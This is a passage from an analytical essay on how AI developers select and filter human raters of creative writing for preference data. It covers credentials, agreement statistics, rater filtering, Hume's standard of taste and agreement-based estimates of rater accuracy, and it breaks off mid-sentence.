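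This accident makes it possible to separate the effect of rank from the effect of talent. The method, called instrumental variables, uses only the part of each pianist's rank that the playing order predicts. That part is unrelated to talent, so if it predicts a better career, the rank itself must have helped. Ginsburgh measured careers by how many of three record catalogs listed the pianist and by marks from twelve music critics, totaling at most 48 points. Each place higher in the ranking added about 0.19 catalogs and 2.4 points. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the calculation also uses the pianist's gender, which the organizers did not assign at random and which could affect a career in other ways.

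The more troubling result for anyone hiring on credentials is that critics, a different set of experts, later gave higher marks to pianists who had been lucky in the draw. An employer who saw a high placing, a list of recordings and good reviews would think several people had independently confirmed the pianist's ability, when these successes were partly due to luck in the draw.

Ginsburgh concludes that the finalists are probably not ranked according to talent. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because a ranking can be partly due to luck and still reflect a good deal of talent. All twelve finalists had also come through earlier rounds that eliminated about seventy others, so reaching the final may be a sounder credential than finishing first instead of fifth. xAI's willingness to accept award finalists as well as winners therefore looks sensible.

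Juries in classical music competitions also frequently include former winners and finalists, whom earlier juries chose, as Asmat, Borowiecki and Law (2023) note in *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?*. In 370 competitions where the audience also gave a prize, the jury and the audience picked the same musician 38 percent of the time. With between five and six finalists on average, random picks would have matched about a fifth of the time. Audience favorites were more likely to win later competitions in some of the analyses, but the juries' first choices were not. Audiences may be the better judges of promise, but these audiences were knowledgeable, and a musician who has just won first prize may have less reason to enter another competition.

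### Making and judging

All five of xAI's conditions for fiction measure success at writing, although much of the job was evaluating a machine's writing. An editor who had spent thirty years choosing and improving other people's novels would not have qualified. xAI did require an ability to critique text, but it didn't ask for proof of that ability comparable to 50,000 sales.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used trained writers as expert readers, explicitly assuming that a good writer is also likely to be a good reader. This is plausible, because most writers read a great deal, and someone who has struggled to end a story will probably notice how another writer managed it.

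Hume's five traits don't include the ability to make things. He says that practice gives people the same dexterity in judging works as in producing them, so there is reason to look for candidates who have practiced judging. Writers may also be more attached than other readers to one way of writing, and may see the author as a rival. Surge's separate score for evaluating writing improves on xAI's list in this respect, if it measures that skill well.

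### Whether credentialed readers choose differently

Expert and non-expert raters can differ a great deal. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas had 60 people and 60 language models write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as stamp, letter and send. Experts rated the human stories as more creative, giving them an average of 3.58 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.33 for the machine stories. Non-experts rated the machine stories higher, at 3.65 compared with 2.45.

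The experts were two graduate students in psychology with experience of creative writing, so their credentials were modest. They also read far more than the non-experts. Each expert rated all 431 stories in the final set, while 96 non-experts rated about 14 each, which gave five ratings for each of 273 stories. The machine stories were repetitive. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. Someone who has read four hundred stories will be tired of a phrase that a reader of fourteen may not have noticed.

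The ratings fit this explanation. Expert scores rose mainly with the distance in meaning between a story and the others written to the same prompt words. Non-expert scores fell with that distance and rose with the number of different words in the story. Hume's remark about admirers of crude painting applies well here, and it suggests that anyone who read enough of the stories might gain some of the experts' advantage. The experts could also tell human from machine stories 94 percent of the time, so they may have been marking down stories they recognized as machine-written.

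Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited readers with much stronger credentials. Their 28 experts came from leading American programs for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree for creative writers. They also recruited 516 general readers online, all with college degrees. The MFA writers and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Readers compared a human passage with a machine one without knowing which was which, and the MFA readers never judged their own work.

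When the models had only instructions and sample passages to work from, the MFA readers chose the machine's passage as the better written about 27 percent of the time. The general readers chose it about 57 percent of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which need some care. They divide the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If $p$ is the share of choices that went to the machine, this gives

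$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The squaring makes preferences look stronger than they were. A split of 73 to 27 in favor of human writing is a preference of less than three to one, but squaring turns it into a ratio of 0.13, which looks like nearly eight to one.

The difference between the groups would still matter a lot, because the group a company hired would determine whether training pushed a model towards prose like the machine's or away from it. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the general readers' choices would score the machine's prose about 0.3 higher than the human prose on average, while one fitted to the MFA readers' choices would score it about 1.0 lower.

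The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups now preferred the machine's writing, the MFA readers 58 percent of the time and the general readers 70 percent.

MFA readers also agreed with one another about quality much more than general readers did. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.41 in the first comparison and 0.67 in the second, against 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers. The MFA readers may have perceived the same things in the passages, or their programs may have taught them to value the same things.

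The MFA readers' distaste for the first set of machine passages has at least two explanations. They may have noticed clichés that other readers missed. The more strongly an AI-detection program identified a passage as machine-written, the less these readers liked it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of that relationship. Or they may have recognized a machine's writing and disliked it for that reason, perhaps because it threatens their livelihood. Their later preference for the author-trained models counts against simple loyalty to fellow writers, but it fits both explanations, because the new passages had fewer clichés and the detector flagged only 3 percent of them, compared with 97 percent of the first set.

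Even if clichés are the whole explanation, that does not settle which readers were right about the passages. Finding the cliché that a reader complained about, like finding the key in Sancho's cask, proves that the reader perceived something real, but not that the passage is worse for someone who has met the phrase only twice. Hume would probably side with the MFA readers, who have probably compared more writing. A company that wants to please the public might reasonably side with the general readers, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues consider more representative of people who buy books.

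### What credentials have in their favor

A publishing record is hard to fake. A candidate can guess what a company wants on a twenty-pair test, or get the answers from a friend, but cannot arrange to have published ten stories over the past decade. Unlike a gold set written by the company's own researchers, the record is also independent of the company. The editors who accepted the stories were not trying to predict what an AI company would like, and the writer was not trying to qualify as a rater, because the job did not exist.

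The record also covers far more work than a qualification test does. An editor who buys a novel has usually read tens of thousands of words and could lose money on a bad decision. That decision is a more serious judgment of the writer than the result of a twenty-click test, although it is a judgment of the writer's prose and only indirectly of their taste.

Screening by credentials also leaves raters free to disagree. The candidate who preferred the slower of two stories fails a test if the gold judgments favor plot. If she has published ten slow stories in good magazines, she qualifies under a rule like xAI's, and so does a thriller writer with a similar record who would have chosen the other story. xAI gave up some of this advantage by turning away poets who write free verse.

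A credential doesn't ensure that its holder will read carefully for an hourly wage. Surge's requirement of hundreds of completed tasks is a reasonable response to this problem. Gizmodo's *xAI Wants to Hire Award-Winning Writers* called the offer insulting to such writers, and if most of them agreed, xAI was choosing from a small and unusual group.

Employers could also learn more from credentials by counting the people who made the decisions instead of the honors. Ten stories that ten editors chose separately are better evidence than a novel whose prize, reviews and sales all followed from one contract. Under xAI's rule, the ten stories counted as one qualification and the novel as four.

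## Removing raters and items that disagree

A company can hire a writer for her ten slow stories and still remove her influence on the model later. Once several raters have judged the same pairs, the company can see who disagrees. It can then drop a rater who often disagrees with the others, drop the pairs that divide people, or train the raters until they give the same answers. Dropping a rater discards all of that person's judgments, including those on pairs where everyone agreed. Dropping a pair discards the question and the record that people answered it differently. Training discards no data, but the raters never record the opinions they would have held without it.

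### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs, so researchers usually report a statistic that allows for chance. For two raters the most common is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each chose every option as often as they actually did, but without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

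Suppose two raters agree on 80 percent of items. If each chooses option A half the time, they will both choose A by chance on 25 percent of items and both choose B on another 25 percent. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is then 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.60. If each chooses A 80 percent of the time, they would agree more often even without reading the items, so $p_e$ rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and kappa falls to (0.8 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

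The calculation depends on what A stands for. If A is just the story on the left, and the company shuffles the positions, raters will choose it about half the time. Kappa is then $2p_o - 1$, so the 65.3 percent agreement among ImageReward's hired raters would give a kappa of about 0.31, ignoring ties. If A means "contains no clichés" and most of the texts contain none, kappa can be low even when raters seldom disagree.

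Plain kappa also treats a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale as a complete disagreement, the same as a 1 and a 10. Krippendorff's alpha can account for the distance between scores, and it works for any number of raters, even if some judged more items than others.

### Careless raters

The first practical reason to remove raters is that some do not read the work. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge summaries of articles. They admitted only people in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. They gave 200 of them a test that included a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and select particular answers. Sixty-two did not follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers on some earlier projects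 discarded as much as 70 percent of the work they collected.

Careless answers do harm even when they are random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a story with a lead of 1 wins 73 percent of choices. If 31 percent of the raters choose at random without reading, it wins only 66 percent, and the fitted lead shrinks to about 0.66. The better story still wins more often, but the company needs more than twice as many judgments to be equally sure of it. Other careless habits add a bias that more judgments don't remove. A rater who always picks the longer text trains the reward model to favor length, and several such raters will agree with one another perfectly, which helps them pass an agreement filter.

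The rest of the test asked candidates six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries, such as whether it was grammatical and whether it was faithful to the article. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with their own and kept the 26 of 200 candidates who made no more than one mistake. As a second step, they asked those 26 to score 40 summaries on how well each captured the important points, which took about an hour. Twelve finished. The two steps together cost $514, or about $43 for each person who passed.

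Eight of the twelve screened raters completed the main task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another, and reached an alpha of 0.534. A group of 276 unscreened people from the same marketplace reached 0.080. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the twelve for stamina and for matching the researchers' answers, not for agreeing with one another, so the higher agreement was not simply built into the selection.

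They also tried removing raters after the work was done, using MACE, a statistical method that estimates each rater's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. With a cutoff of 0.5, they kept 19 percent of the unscreened raters, and alpha rose to 0.380. With a cutoff of 0.7, alpha reached 0.754, well above the screened group's, but fewer than 8 percent of the raters remained. That left an average of 1.2 raters for each set of summaries, and none for 12 of the 30 sets. A developer who keeps removing raters can reach very high agreement because so few remain to disagree.

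Disagreement can still be a useful clue. One rater who had passed the first step had much lower agreement than the others in the second. According to timing records, this person usually submitted scores in less time than most people would need to read the article. Removing this rater raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. The timing records justify the removal more than the disagreement does, because a careful reader with unusual opinions could have had the same agreement figures but would have taken longer to submit scores.

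### Consistent answers and correct ones

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the screened raters were right. They drew 50 questions from the main task and compared the group's median scores with those of experts. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. This interval is too wide to support any conclusion, and the researchers acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee correct judgments. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.83 with the same experts' scores (0.41 to 0.96), so the experts' judgments were not just noise.

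The screened raters' scores did correlate with those of a second group, supplied by the recruiting service CloudResearch. The second group's correlation with the experts was 0.08, again with a very wide interval. So the two groups, which were screened differently, had something in common, but the experiment could not show that it was accuracy. And the task was fairly factual, since anyone can check whether a piece of information appears in both summaries.

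Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability but much weaker evidence of validity, because raters can agree for any reason that affects them all, such as the quality of a text, its length, a phrase in the instructions or a shared teacher. *Beyond Correctness* provides a possible example. It checked for large differences in length within a pair, yet the English texts that raters preferred averaged 1,450 words, while the rejected ones averaged 840 (the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790). Agreement would be high whether the better texts needed more room or the raters liked long texts.

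Reliability still matters for validity, because random error limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. In the standard theory of measurement, a score with reliability $r$ cannot correlate above $\sqrt{r}$ with any other quantity, including the true quality of the work. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.25 because both are often guessing, neither rater's scores can correlate with quality above 0.5.

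That theory counts every difference between raters as error, which is reasonable when raters are guessing but not when their tastes differ. If one rater likes slow stories and another likes twists, both may judge carefully and consistently. A low correlation between them doesn't show that either is guessing. Specialists in educational testing usually hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. Pamela Moss, who studies assessment, has questioned that view for tests that rely on judging people's work.

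### Dropping the pairs that divide people

Removing items seems gentler than removing people, since nobody loses a job or has all their judgments deleted. The filter for *Beyond Correctness* keeps a pair of texts only if at least two of three raters prefer the same one and the scores differ by at least one point. If raters had to choose between the two texts, at least two of the three would always agree, so the majority rule would remove nothing. It can remove pairs here because the raters scored each text separately, from 0 to 3, and could give both the same score.

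Even together, the two rules are not very strict. If the gap means a difference in average scores, three raters choosing at random, with all four scores equally likely, would satisfy both rules on about 35 percent of pairs. The benchmark's quality therefore depends more on its raters than on this filter. Ma and colleagues used a much stricter agreement rule for HPSv3.

The filter affects which kinds of pairs remain. In English, the preferred texts had an average score of 2.91, where 3 means creative and fit for publication. The rejected ones averaged 1.60, between "formulaic" and "competent". If the raters had given a 3 to both a slow story and one with a twist, the filter would have removed the pair because the scores were equal. The remaining pairs can test whether a reward model distinguishes a publishable text from a predictable one. That is already hard, as four conventional reward models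 matched the raters only 52.7 percent of the time on average. But the pairs can reveal little about which kind of publishable story a model prefers.

In training data, the same kind of filter removes direct evidence that people are evenly split on some pairs. *Rewarding Creativity* describes a way to sort difficult pairs without discarding them. Screenwriters had chosen between the stories in more than 4,000 pairs. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair twice, once in each order, and selected the pairs where both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 qualified, not many more than the quarter that would qualify if Gemini chose at random. The researchers used these pairs in the first stage of training, to teach the reward model to give reasons for its choices. They used the rest in the second stage, which rewarded the model for matching the screenwriter, so a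 screenwriter's judgment still counted when Gemini disagreed with it.

They were less cautious with additional pairs that no screenwriter had judged. They kept a pair only if several AI models all chose the same story regardless of which was shown first, and then treated that choice as correct. On the project's test set, two of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with screenwriters only 60 and 62 percent of the time. The models are probably more accurate when they are unanimous, since those pairs are likely to be easier, but they may also share a mistaken preference.

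### Letting the most typical raters check the others

A project can also use agreement to decide who checks everyone else's work. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated how well AI models plan, write and revise long texts. To check whether they could trust their automated judge, they hired 36 people with writing backgrounds to score machine-written texts from 1 to 5. Two people scored each text, and they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87.

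The instructions probably account for some of this agreement. For example, when a model had to fill a gap in an article, raters were told to treat a reference passage as worth 4 points and to give less than 3 for a factual error or a pointless repetition. The texts also came from models of very different ability, which makes agreement easier.

Feng and colleagues averaged the two scores to preserve the diversity of human judgments. But for the data they planned to release, they asked the five experts who had agreed most with the others to recheck all the annotations. They do not report how many scores the five changed. Choosing these experts made sense if they mostly corrected slips, such as factual errors that others had missed, because careful people make fewer slips and so tend to agree with each other. But people with ordinary preferences also agree with others more often, so agreement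 alone doesn't show whether an expert is careful or just has typical preferences. An expert with a rare but well-founded opinion would probably not be among the five, and would have her scores rechecked by them.

### Training raters into agreement

Schools and examination boards faced this problem long before AI developers did. *(Re)Articulating Writing Assessment* recounts that researchers were calling essay tests unreliable as early as 1912, because independent raters often gave the same essay different marks. The College Board, which runs admissions tests for American universities, stopped using essays in 1941.

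Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, describe two ways examiners made such marks more consistent. Both are forms of holistic scoring, in which a reader gives the whole essay one mark. In pooled scoring, readers have little or no training, and the examiners average their marks, however far apart they are, without asking anyone to change a mark. The English county of Devon adopted this method in 1940 for about 2,500 children seeking secondary school places, with four teachers marking each essay. If any two teachers' marks had a correlation of 0.5, the average of four teachers' marks would be fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.8 with the average mark from four similar teachers.

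For decades, the most popular method in the United States was what Haswell and Elliot call adjusted scoring. Examiners trained readers in depth, using scoring guides and sample essays, and did not accept large differences between their scores. A senior reader might settle those differences.

Davida Charney, a scholar of writing, published an influential critique of holistic scoring in 1984. According to Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Charney listed training, with its peer pressure, monitoring and fast reading, among the things that produce agreement. She listed tiredness, personal criteria and thoughtful responses to the text among the things that reduce it. She argued that rating has to be quick and superficial to be reliable. If she was right, high agreement might mean that raters had not read closely enough to differ. Gardiner (2004), in *Composition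 Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, reports a related objection, that hasty readers let their first impressions determine the mark.

Lumley cites two replies from researchers in writing assessment. In a 1993 study, Brian Huot found evidence that thoughtful reading does not necessarily make scores less reliable. Sara Weigle found that training increased agreement because raters came to understand the terms and levels of the scale in the same way. Weigle's finding is a good defense of at least some training, since raters, like the critics Hume describes, may mean different things by the same word. A rater who learns what an examiner means by "cohesion" has not given up any of her own taste.

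Lumley's own study gives some support to both sides. Four experienced raters for an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions marked 24 texts while saying aloud what they were thinking. Their scores were fairly consistent, with correlations between pairs of raters from 0.71 to 0.91. But first impressions strongly influenced them, and they had to reconcile those impressions with a scale that did not cover everything they noticed. Lumley concludes that training can make scores consistent, but that the relationship between the scale and the quality of the text "remains obscure". (Lumley deliberately chose texts that had received surprising scores, so ordinary ones may cause less trouble.)

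*Beyond Correctness* trained its raters with consensus examples and group discussions, which resembles adjusted scoring, and measured their agreement at the end of the training. The qualification test had already favored people who could reason in the rubric's terms. There were only eleven raters, seven for Chinese and four for English, so three of the same four people judged each English pair. They scored the texts independently, but they had already learned together what kind of text should get a 3.

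After a discussion, a rater may change her answer because she accepts that she overlooked a detail, much as Hume's bad critic does when someone shows him a principle of art at work. She may also give in because the others outnumber her. Agreement rises equally either way, so a developer could learn more by recording each rater's answers before the discussion and her reasons for any change afterwards.

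### Experts who agree without training

The psychologist Teresa Amabile took a different approach in 1982 with the Consensual Assessment Technique, a method for measuring the creativity of works such as collages and poems. An experimenter recruits judges who know the field, such as artists for collages, but does not train them or give them a definition of creativity. The judges work alone, see the works in different orders, and rate them relative to one another instead of against an ideal. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the experimenter can check whether they are distinguishing creativity from those qualities.

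Charney's criticism is much weaker here, because nobody pressures the judges to agree. Any agreement is more likely to come from the works, or from something the judges had learned before they arrived. The latter is a serious possibility for experts with similar educations, such as Chakrabarty and colleagues' MFA readers.

Amabile defines a work as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Under this definition, suitable observers who independently agree can't be wrong about whether a work is creative. This may be good enough for an experimenter comparing two groups of children's collages, but the experimenter still has to decide which observers are suitable, which is Hume's problem of how to recognize a true judge.

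The reliability reported in such a study usually describes the average of the whole panel's ratings, so it can be high even when individual experts often differ. If ten judges' ratings have an average correlation of only 0.3 with one another, the reliability of their combined rating is still about 0.81. The experimenter can therefore get a stable result without dropping any judges.

An AI developer could do something similar by having a larger number of experienced raters judge each pair and training on how many preferred each story. A six-to-four split would then stay in the data as a small lead, instead of being dropped or recorded as unanimous. This costs more than using three raters, and the developer would still have to remove people who click without reading. Attention checks and timing records can identify many of them without penalizing anyone for preferring the slower story.

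## When agreement reveals accuracy, and when the argument is circular

A developer can use attention checks and timing records to tell whether a rater read both stories, but not whether the rater judged them well. Developers often use agreement to assess judgment, reasoning that someone who usually gives the same answers as good raters is probably a good rater too. This works only if the developer knows by some other means that those raters are good.

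### The circle in Hume's essay

Hume's critics have made a similar complaint about him. The best-known version is the philosopher Peter Kivy's, in *Hume's standard of taste* (1967). As Windsor quotes it, good works of art are the ones that good critics approve, good critics are the ones with the five traits, and critics with the five traits are the ones who approve good works. Someone who doesn't already know which works or which critics are good can't use this to find either.

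Kivy thought that Hume could mostly escape. In his view only practice and comparison require works already known to be good. He proposed to find people with delicate taste by looking for what Hume calls delicacy of passion, a tendency to feel the events of life very strongly, which Hume says is much like delicacy of taste. Windsor doubts that one is a sign of the other. Hume advises people with delicate passions to cultivate their taste as a remedy, which suggests that he did not expect them to have good taste already. That leaves delicacy of taste, the trait an employer of raters would most like to test, exposed to the objection. (Windsor's own defence of Hume relies on works with a lasting reputation.)

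Jeffrey Wieand, another philosopher, pointed out that the circle affects how people find true judges, not what makes someone a true judge. The verdicts of true judges might settle which works are beautiful even if nobody could tell who the judges were. Windsor accepts the distinction but thinks it does little to help Hume's argument, because it leaves no reason to believe a standard of taste exists. The distinction also applies to rater pools. A developer who picks raters by circular reasoning may have picked excellent ones, but the reasoning is no evidence that they are.

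### The same circle in a rater pool

A developer argues in a circle by defining quality as whatever the selected raters prefer, then citing the quality of the stories they chose as evidence that they were the right people to hire. Under that definition, even raters chosen by lottery would prefer the better stories. The definition is harmless if the developer only wants to predict what the selected raters will choose. Amabile's definition of creativity is close to this one, but her method avoids the circularity if the experimenter chooses judges for their knowledge of the field, before anyone has seen their ratings.

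Screening against gold judgments can also be circular, though with more steps. Candidates qualify by matching the gold judgments, the developer trusts those judgments because experienced raters made them, and it trusts the raters because they agree with other experienced raters. Kivy made a related objection to Hume's traits, that saying a critic has good sense praises him as well as describing him, so identifying good critics already requires a value judgment. ImageReward's test partly had this problem, because Xu and colleagues compared candidates' judgments with those of the majority of annotators as well as with their own. There was better reason to trust the twenty artists behind HPSv3, because their profession is some evidence of skill independent of their agreement with other raters.

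The easiest mistake is to select data for agreement and then report that agreement as proof that the data are good. Suppose ten raters judge 100,000 pairs of stories by tossing coins, without reading the stories, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which at least nine raters gave the same answer. About 2,100 pairs will remain. On those pairs, two raters picked at random will agree 82 percent of the time, more often than either group of InstructGPT labelers did.

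The developer can avoid this by choosing raters on one set of pairs and measuring their agreement on another. Raters who tossed coins and happened to agree on the first set will agree only about 50 percent of the time on the second. If the chosen raters still agree, they have something real in common, though it may only be a preference for long stories.

### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

There is a serious argument for trusting agreement even when nobody has an answer key. If a question has a right answer, people who know the subject will tend to agree on it, while people who don't will make different mistakes. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) develops this argument for questions with two possible answers.

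Suppose $N$ raters answer the same questions, and rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. Suppose also that the raters' errors are independent, so that knowing one rater got a question wrong doesn't change the chance that another did. Raters $i$ and $k$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(i \text{ and } k \text{ agree}) = p_i p_k + (1-p_i)(1-p_k)$$

Now let $S_i$ be rater $i$'s average agreement with the other $N-1$ raters, and compare it with the same average for rater $j$. The agreement between $i$ and $j$ themselves counts equally in both averages, so it cancels. Each of the $N-2$ remaining raters, such as $k$, contributes the difference between agreeing with $j$ and agreeing with $i$:

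$$[p_j p_k + (1-p_j)(1-p_k)] - [p_i p_k + (1-p_i)(1-p_k)] = (p_j - p_i)(2p_k - 1)$$

Adding these contributions and dividing by $N-1$ gives

$$E(S_j) - E(S_i) = (p_j - p_i) \times \frac{N-2}{N-1} \times (2p^* - 1)$$

where $p^*$ is the mean accuracy of the remaining raters and $E$ means the value to expect over many questions. As long as $p^*$ is above 0.5, the more accurate of two raters will agree more with the rest of the pool. If it is exactly 0.5, agreement reveals nothing about accuracy. If it is below 0.5, the better rater agrees less.

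Suppose a pool of ten raters includes one who is right 90 percent of the time and one who is right 70 percent of the time. If the other eight have a mean accuracy of 0.6, the two raters' expected agreement differs by only 3.6 percentage points. If the other eight have a mean accuracy of 0.8, the gap is 10.7 points. A small gap is harder to detect because developers see only a limited number of answers. On 20 questions, by the usual approximation and with the other eight equally accurate, the better rater would show higher agreement roughly four times in five in the weaker pool and more than nine times in ten in the stronger one. A developer with a mediocre pool therefore needs more questions to find the good raters, but also has the most to gain from finding them.

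Kurvers and colleagues also consider comparing each rater with a single person instead of a whole pool, which fits qualification tests. If the gold judgments are right with probability $q$, and candidates' errors are independent of the errors in the gold judgments, two candidates' expected match rates differ by $(p_j - p_i)(2q - 1)$. Gold judgments that are right more often than wrong will therefore put candidates in the correct order on average, although any errors in them make the differences look smaller.

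A fixed pass mark can reject an accurate candidate because of errors in the gold set. If the HPSv3 gold judgments were right on 80 percent of pairs, a candidate who was right on every pair would fail the test about 37 percent of the time. A developer who suspects such errors would do better to rank the candidates and take those at the top.

### Radiologists, forecasters and city populations

Kurvers and colleagues tested the prediction on four datasets, all with known answers. For the mammograms, the answer was whether the woman was diagnosed with cancer within 12 months or remained free of it for two years. For the skin lesions, the answer came from pathologists' examination of tissue. The forecasts concerned events such as whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011, and the last dataset consisted of questions about which of two American cities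 had more inhabitants.

| Task | People | Questions | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma in images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasts | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Larger of two cities | 99 people recruited at a university | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These are rank correlations, which compare how people rank on the two measures. They are high for a method that doesn't use the correct answers. The correlation may be weaker for mammograms partly because only 27 of the 155 cases were cancer. The agreement measure counted every case equally, but the accuracy score gave the cancer cases half the total weight, so a radiologist could agree with colleagues about the many healthy women and still be poor at finding cancer.

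Kurvers and colleagues also avoided selecting and testing people on the same answers. They ranked people by agreement on one random set of questions and measured their accuracy on different ones. People with high agreement were more accurate than average in all four datasets, and about 20 to 30 questions were enough to identify them reliably. The researchers also drew groups of three at random and had each group decide by majority. Groups whose members agreed more with each other made more accurate decisions.

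That last result fits poorly with OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT, where the labelers who had passed the screening agreed with each other less often than the unscreened ones did. If every comparison had a right answer, and the labelers within each group were equally accurate and made independent errors, their agreement rates would imply accuracies of about 84 percent for the screened labelers and 87 percent for the unscreened ones. On these assumptions, screening made the pool slightly worse. Perhaps the screened labelers disagreed more because they noticed more. If so, agreement isn't a simple measure of accuracy for this kind of work, which weakens the case for using it to screen candidates.

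### What has to be true of the stories

The theorem applies to a pair of stories only if one is better than the other. Otherwise there is no right answer, and "accuracy" is undefined. One could replace accuracy with the probability of choosing the more popular story, and the algebra would still hold. But it would then prove only that people who usually choose the more popular story agree more with other people, which is obvious and doesn't show whether they have good taste.

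Agreement might help to show which pairs have a right answer. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, uses this idea to explain why Hume asks for a joint verdict instead of a single judge's opinion. Suppose two people disagree about a poem and consult a true judge, who sides with one of them. The other can still say that the difference is blameless, the kind Hume attributes to temperament or age. This becomes harder to maintain as more true judges take the same side. Shelley's judges are ideal and never make mistakes, so their agreement only has to rule out a blameless difference.

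Real raters can be wrong, so their agreement shows accuracy only if shared mistakes are also ruled out. Shelley's argument also requires judges who differ in temperament, age and background. Ten judges aged twenty might all prefer Ovid to Horace, and by Hume's account that would not make Ovid the better poet. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* argues that the joint verdict is the standard because it includes the judges' blameless differences, not because the judges converge. If so, a developer who deletes the pairs on which good raters disagree is deleting part of the standard Hume was looking for.

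The theorem also requires the pool to do better than chance, and a developer cannot check this from agreement data alone. If every rater's accuracy $p$ is replaced with $1-p$, the formula for agreement gives the same value, because the chance of both raters being right and the chance of both being wrong trade places. Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first and second would agree 74 percent of the time, the first and third 66 percent, and the second and third 62 percent. Raters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same three figures, but in that pool the rater who agrees most with the others is the one who is wrong most often.

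Kurvers and colleagues think it reasonable to expect raters to do better than chance on most two-way questions. That is surely true for questions about cancer or city populations, and it is also reasonable for pairs like Ogilby and Milton. It is less obviously reasonable for pairs in which something attractive but superficial draws most readers to the worse story.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment suggests how this could happen. In the first comparison, general readers tended to prefer the machine's passages and MFA readers the human ones. If the human passage was better in every pair, the general readers were right only 43 percent of the time; if the machine's was, the MFA readers were right only 27 percent of the time. The truth was probably more mixed, but under either assumption one group of educated, attentive people did worse than chance. The MFA readers agreed with one another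 much more than the general readers did, but their level of agreement would have been the same whether they were mostly right or mostly wrong.

Under the theorem's assumptions, though, the developer only has to find out which of two mirror-image pools is the real one, and a few pairs with known answers could settle that. One possible source is the script pairs for *DramaGrow*, which the researchers deliberately altered. The raters would have to be about as good on these pairs as on the rest, and they may not be, because spotting a deliberately damaged scene is easier than choosing between two good endings.

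### Shared mistakes

Independent errors are probably the assumption that real pools violate most. Kurvers and colleagues simulated a mild violation by having nine raters follow a tenth to varying degrees while keeping each rater's overall accuracy fixed. More accurate raters still tended to agree more, except when the raters followed the leader as closely as possible and answered very few questions. But every follower in a given simulation was equally inclined to follow. The researchers warn that the relationship between accuracy and agreement can fail when errors are more strongly connected within some subgroups than others, even if the pool as a whole does better than chance.

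A small subgroup is enough. Suppose three of ten raters always choose the longer story, without saying so and perhaps without realizing it. If the longer story is better in 60 percent of pairs, each of the three is right 60 percent of the time. The other seven read carefully and are right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

A careful reader agrees with each of the other careful readers on 68 percent of pairs and with each of the three raters who go by length on 56 percent, for an average of 64 percent. A rater who goes by length agrees with each of the seven careful readers on 56 percent of pairs but with the other two length raters on every pair, for an average of about 66 percent. The three least accurate raters therefore have the highest average agreement. With six length raters and four careful readers, the length raters would average 80 percent and the careful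 readers 60 percent. A developer that dropped raters with low agreement would then drop all the careful readers, even though mean accuracy in that pool is 68 percent, well above chance.

Kurvers and colleagues found no sign of such subgroups in their four datasets. Radiologists can learn from later diagnoses that they were wrong, which gives them some chance to correct a shared bad habit. Raters of fiction usually get no such correction, and if their feedback is an agreement score, they may learn the habit from it.

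Even without subgroups, there are questions that most people get wrong, which Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked" cases. On these, people who agreed more with others were not more likely to be right. Their method finds people who are good on average, but not those who can solve problems that everyone else gets wrong. If the slower of two stories is better for a reason that most raters miss, a candidate who sees the reason gets no credit.

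### Estimating competence without an answer key

Anthropologists had faced the same problem earlier. A researcher who asks people in an unfamiliar community which illnesses are contagious will get conflicting answers, and won't know which answers are correct locally or which people are well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a way to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among the people asked. Their method, the cultural consensus model, assumes that one set of answers applies to everybody, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally difficult.

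Each person has a competence, $D$, which is the probability of knowing the answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know the answer guesses. With two options, half the guesses are right, so the chance of a right answer is

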